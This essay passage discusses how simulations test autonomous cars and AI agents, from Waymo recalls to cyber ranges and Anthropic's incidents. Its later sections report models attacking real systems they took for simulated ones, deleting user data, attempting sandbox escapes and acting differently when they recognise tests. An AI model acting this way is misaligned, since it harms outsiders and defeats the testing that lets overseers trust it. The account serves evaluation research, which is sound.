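About two months after that announcement, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on, so the mistake was in how it responded to the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo's simulated floods had not prevented the failure, but the report doesn't mention simulation, so it is unclear whether Waymo had simulated a similar road and missed the problem or had never tried one.

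An earlier recall shows how an update can expose a fault in older software. A long-standing feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past while its lights were still flashing. The cars received 12 citations but hit no one, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

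Waymo deployed a correction in November "following successful validation". But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents there from 12 and 14 January 2026. The validation, whatever it involved, did not reproduce every situation around a real school bus.

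The problem with construction zones also returned. After its cars entered such zones 13 times in April and May, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software in June and resumed freeway driving. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from state freeways, reporting that three had driven into restricted construction zones (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) attributes the new recall to 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so its good results do not apply to freeway driving.

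Recalls are a biased sample of faults, although critics of simulation can fairly cite these cases. Recalls include only the faults that got past all of Waymo's testing, and the faults that simulation caught never became public. Nobody can calculate the share of faults that simulation catches without both numbers.

The school-bus case also supports using more simulation. Before every release, a developer can rerun thousands of simulated school-bus encounters overnight, including every encounter that has gone wrong before. It can't stage that many with real buses. These reruns would be a good defence against the return of known faults, but a much weaker one against situations that nobody has added to the simulation. Developers still discover those mainly through real driving.

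### What regulators accept as evidence

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a Global Technical Regulation. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Neither regulation relies on a single pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles.

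That evidence has to come from virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. S&amp;P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the testing methods must be credible. For a simulator, this means the manufacturer has to justify trusting its results before using them in the safety case. Earlier UN guidelines call this a credibility assessment and divide it into five questions:

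1. What can the simulator model, and what can't it?
2. How accurately does it reproduce real measurements?
3. Are its code and data sound?
4. Do the people who run it have the right training?
5. Does it suit this vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive?

Engineers can't answer the second question inside the simulator, which is one reason to keep the physical tests. On a track, they can send a dummy into the car's path 50 times and compare the real braking distances with the simulated ones. This checks the sensors, the brakes and the software's reactions, but because the engineers control the dummy, it doesn't show how often people step out or whether they freeze, run or turn back. Those figures can come only from observing real streets, and only road driving is likely to reveal a hazard missing from the list of cases. Each number in the earlier example's crash estimate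 therefore needs its own kind of evidence.

Supporters of simulation can point out that physical tests will never contain enough rare events, so a regulator who refused simulated evidence would have to approve cars with almost no information about their worst failures. Sceptics can reply that the manufacturer usually builds the simulator, chooses the cases and sets their frequencies, and that outsiders can rarely rerun the tests. A credibility assessment partly answers that objection, but its value depends on how closely authorities inspect the simulator, and the rules are too new for anyone to know how closely they will. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology". Developers also still test on roads. Companies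 with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

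## Software agents in simulated workplaces and networks

Developers also use simulators to test agents that work entirely in software, before letting them handle real money, customers or computers. These agents are built on language models, which are neural networks that generate text. A program turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email program.
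2. It writes some reasoning and a request to use one of the tools.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Air drag and friction don't matter for software agents, so simulations of their work avoid much of the inaccuracy of robot simulators. But a language model can pick up on signs that a situation is a test, or wrongly conclude that it is one, and act differently as a result, a problem that physical simulators don't have.

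### What the simulator consists of

In a test, developers replace some or all of the systems that the agent's tools connect to. An email tool may record messages without sending them, and the customers may be scripts or other language models. The instructions describe the rest of the situation, such as which company the agent works for and that it has no internet access. A language model can also make up the tools' results during the test, much as a learned world model makes up camera images for a robot. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in some of its experiments.

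A simulated office network can run the same operating systems as a real one, so its machines may behave very realistically. The larger errors tend to be in how people, defences and consequences are simulated, and most have counterparts in physical simulators. Several examples below come from the cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

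| In physical simulators | In software simulators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who react unrealistically | Users played by a model | Messages that read as if a model wrote them |
| Opponents who don't fight back | No active defenders | AISI's ranges |
| No penalty for near-collisions | No penalty for setting off alarms | AISI's ranges |
| Unrealistic starting positions | Access to the network already gained | AISI's earlier ranges |

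AISI itself lists the lack of defenders and of penalties for triggering alarms as differences from well-defended real networks. The first row comes from Anthropic's tests, where using a model to play the customer can cause two errors at once. The model may ask for different things than a real customer would, and its writing style may reveal that the situation is a test.

### A simulated vending business and a real shop

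Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, built Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some models build up substantial net worth over a simulated year, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tested the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers.

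The real shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent was good at finding suppliers but priced metal cubes below cost without checking, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

Customers also talked the agent into discounts. It offered 25 percent off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers, as one of them pointed out. At 25 percent off, a shop loses money on anything priced less than a third above cost. The agent said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. A simulation whose customers only decide whether to buy at the listed price would not reveal this weakness.

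The contrast with Vending-Bench is weaker evidence than a paired trial would be. The simulated successes came from several models, and Anthropic said its staff were not typical customers. The real shop was also partly simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which went much better.

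| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Set-up | One agent with basic tools | Customer records, visible costs, a web browser, a fixed routine for quoting prices, and a second agent as manager |
| Result | Lost money | Few weeks with a loss |

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better models, because the developers also changed the tools and instructions. Anthropic thinks the routine for quoting prices was among the most useful changes. It also says it helped that the customers, who were its own staff, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so some of the later profit may not be due to improvements in the agent.

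The manager's results show how a single measure can mislead. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of a sale. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The agent made a profit but was still vulnerable to customers who tried to cheat it. It nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found new ways to get goods for free. Real customers look for any remaining weakness, including those that a simulation's designers didn't think to script. Anthropic concludes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

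Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the machine led to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. Their opening shows that the developers were willing to try bigger businesses, but it isn't evidence that the agents run them profitably.

### Breaking into a simulated company

Performance on hacking tests has improved even faster. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten attempts in AISI's tests.

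AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

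| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is strong evidence of skill, but how far it applies to real companies depends on three conditions of the test.

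First, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore says the results don't reflect performance in public use. They are more relevant to cases where someone steals a model or gets around its safeguards. Second, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which may have made the task easier.

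The third condition, the lack of active defenders, could matter most in a long attack. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, like the one in The Last Ones, and that defenders have a 5 percent chance of stopping it at each step. It would then succeed

0.95³² ≈ 19 percent

of the time. If the chance of being stopped were 10 percent per step, it would succeed only 3 percent of the time. But attackers can try again. At $168 an attempt, a success rate of 3 percent would still cost only about $5,000 per successful attack, provided that the defenders learned nothing from the failures. Defenders would therefore make the models less reliable without necessarily making them harmless.

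The 12 runs are also weak evidence about other networks. By the method used for the dogfights, 12 wins out of 12 give a lower bound of 78 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, but only against Zero Energy. AISI has tested only one network hardened like this, and a single success gives a lower bound of 5 percent on the share of such networks the model could break into. More runs on Zero Energy wouldn't raise that bound.

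Tests on real products help fill this gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol both here and on the simulated network. It succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy but failed most of the medium and hard challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in some real products despite never solving Zero Energy. The tasks differ too much to measure a sim-to-real gap, but the results are a reason not to take 100 percent on one network to mean near-certain success elsewhere.

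AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a hardened target, so results on it are good evidence of the second ability, but they can't establish the first.

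The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on real organisations since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. None of the attacks used new kinds of weakness, and many relied on cheap open models. They are evidence that agents can attack poorly defended organisations, as the early ranges suggested, but they don't yet show the kind of original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The NCSC issued a warning without waiting for such a case. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), published on the day of AISI's announcement, says that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. That seems right, because defenders who wait for proof from real attacks will get it too late to prepare.

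### When the agent recognises a test

An agent can't break into a hardened network by accident, so success in a cyber range demonstrates at least some real ability. Conduct is harder to infer, because a model may do something harmful in a test and refuse to do it in real use, or the reverse, depending on what it thinks the situation is. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

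Let b be the share of cases that a model treats as a test. Let s be its rate of harmful behaviour in those cases and r its rate in the others. Its overall rate is

b·s + (1 − b)·r.

When an agent treats most tests as tests, its results mostly show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. In real use it should rarely think so, and its results mostly depend on how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. For example, two hypothetical models might each treat 80 percent of tests, and 2 percent of real tasks, as tests.

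| | s | r | Harm in tests | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, more careful when tested | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Model B, careless when nothing seems real | 30% | 0% | 24% | 0.6% |

B looks far worse in the tests, although A does about eight times as much harm in real use. An assessor who doesn't know which way a model's behaviour shifts between tests and real use can't tell whether its test score is too high or too low.

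Anthropic measured how models described their surroundings in a simulated hacking exercise that they could complete only by breaking the rules. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. In 76 percent of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively. In every such run, they first stated that the environment was simulated.

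The data don't show that r is zero or that the models would behave well in reality. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in about 123 of its 150 runs, so it can have treated everything as real in at most the other 27. Even if it did so in all 27, that many runs without severe harm would be compatible with a harm rate of 10 percent. Anthropic also warns that models don't always write down everything that affects their behaviour, so a count of written remarks can miss some evaluation awareness.

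These harm rates probably overstate how often agents would cause harm in real use. In these tests, a program tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set tasks that can't be completed honestly. The models also correctly identified the environment as simulated. If clumsy messages gave this away, the results partly reflect the test's lack of realism.

Anthropic expects the opposite error, in which tests understate harm, to become more serious as models grow more capable, because the models may recognise tests and behave better in them. Software that monitors a model's reasoning can also fail to detect that the reasoning is misleading. A low rate of harm in recognisable tests is therefore weak evidence of safety. A high rate is more informative, because it at least reveals a kind of behaviour that developers need to rule out in real use.

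### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the exercises had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 runs, and added a fourth in September. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in exercises built by Irregular, which also ran the tests on real products.

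| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, then downloaded and deleted user data |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outsider's system, then stopped when it recognised that its target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system after failing to abort an impossible task |

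In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it shouldn't have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

The best evidence for the change comes from Mythos 5, which clearly said that what it saw came from the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions during the incident. Anthropic then showed the same tool results to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier steps. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence, but once it had begun a course of action, it interpreted almost everything in a way that allowed it to continue.

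Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the incident after changing what it had just seen. When the model saw stronger signs that the target was real shortly before it committed to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still took the prohibited actions in about 45 percent of runs, roughly as often as before. When a line in the results explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

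Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, and its rate of engaging with the target stayed at just under 70 percent when it was given a further sign of this. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So an agent that knows it is in the real world may still behave badly if it assumes that it has permission, and a test that only makes the environment look more realistic wouldn't uncover this.

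Training in simulators may have contributed to the problem. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training tasks are simulated. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts, for example on a mock website, on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true. SkyDreamer's first policies learned to overwork a drone's motors because simulated motors don't burn out, and a model trained on mock websites may similarly learn that its actions harm no one.

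Anthropic doesn't claim to have found the cause, but it found that further training on tasks where the right response is to stop reduced this kind of biased reasoning. Better instructions about the environment alone wouldn't be enough. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in another test, where testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

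Three incidents in 141,006 runs don't establish a rate of misconduct, because that total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most models may never have tried. The first search also missed some transcripts. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, which is better evidence that such incidents were rare within Anthropic. But most of those transcripts presumably didn't combine an impossible task with an open connection, and the scan can't show what the models would have done under those conditions.

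Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. As with the bell-pressing robot, which failed until its developers varied the height of the table, the missing factor is easy to add once someone has thought of it.

### Forecasting conduct from simulations and replays

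After the incidents, Anthropic tried to forecast how other models would behave in similar situations. It used new simulated exercises and replays of the real transcripts, but neither produces a stable forecast.

Two of the simulated exercises measured related forms of misconduct. One was the hacking task that produced the 82 percent figure for Mythos 5. The other gave models ordinary software jobs that they couldn't finish without trying to escape their sandbox, the closed-off environment they were supposed to work in.

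| Model | Severe harm in hacking task | Attempts to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The Spearman rank correlation between the two columns is exactly 0, so a model's rank on one exercise does not, on average, help predict its rank on the other. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model across all its replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Eight models are too few to prove that the two kinds of misconduct are unrelated. Still, if neither exercise predicts the ranking on the other, it is doubtful that either predicts the ranking in real use. The same caution applies to AISI's September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more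 often than earlier OpenAI models.

In a third exercise, modelled on an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's released models attacked. To check whether the exercise could provoke an attack at all, Anthropic also tested a model it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that model attacked in 38 percent of runs. The exercise could therefore provoke an attack, so the zero result for the released models is more informative, though the exercise was a simplified version of the real events.

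In a replay, developers cut off a real transcript just before an important decision and let a model continue from there many times. Everything before the cut is authentic. Developers can check the method by replaying a model's own transcript and comparing the continuations with what the model really did.

| Model and decision | What it really did | How often it did so in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, committing to its plan | Went ahead | About 77% |
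| Internal model, approaching outside systems | Went ahead | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.7, finding the real company | Went ahead | About 83% |
| Internal model, recognising a real target | Stopped | About 5.5% |

The most common replayed choice matches the real one in three of the four cases. That is a very small test of accuracy, and Anthropic picked the decisions because it already knew that they had mattered. The mismatch is the most useful result, because it suggests that the internal model would usually have carried on after recognising its target, although it stopped in the real incident. Someone who saw only the real incident might credit the model with good judgement. A single real outcome can therefore be as misleading as a simulated one, and replays are an easy way to check whether it was typical.

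Replays are less reliable when the transcript comes from a different model than the one being tested. Opus 5 declined to continue in all replays of the Mythos 5 incident, about half of those from Opus 4.7, and almost none of those from the internal model. A developer with only one of these transcripts could have concluded that Opus 5 was safe or that it would attack almost every time, depending on the transcript. In the exercise that Opus 5 carried out from the beginning, it caused severe harm in 31 percent of runs.

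The disagreement probably arises because the new model in a replay continues from decisions it might never have made, just as a simulated car in replayed traffic meets drivers who can't react to it. Earlier steps strongly influence what a model does next. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. Cutting the transcript at a different point can therefore change the forecast as much as switching models.

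Replays of incidents also can't show how often such situations arise. To estimate that, a developer would need a random sample of ordinary tasks, with the dangerous ones in their natural proportion. The developer could run a new model on them before release, record a predicted rate for each kind of misconduct, and compare it with the rate in monitored use. After several releases, the errors in those predictions would show how far to trust the next prediction.
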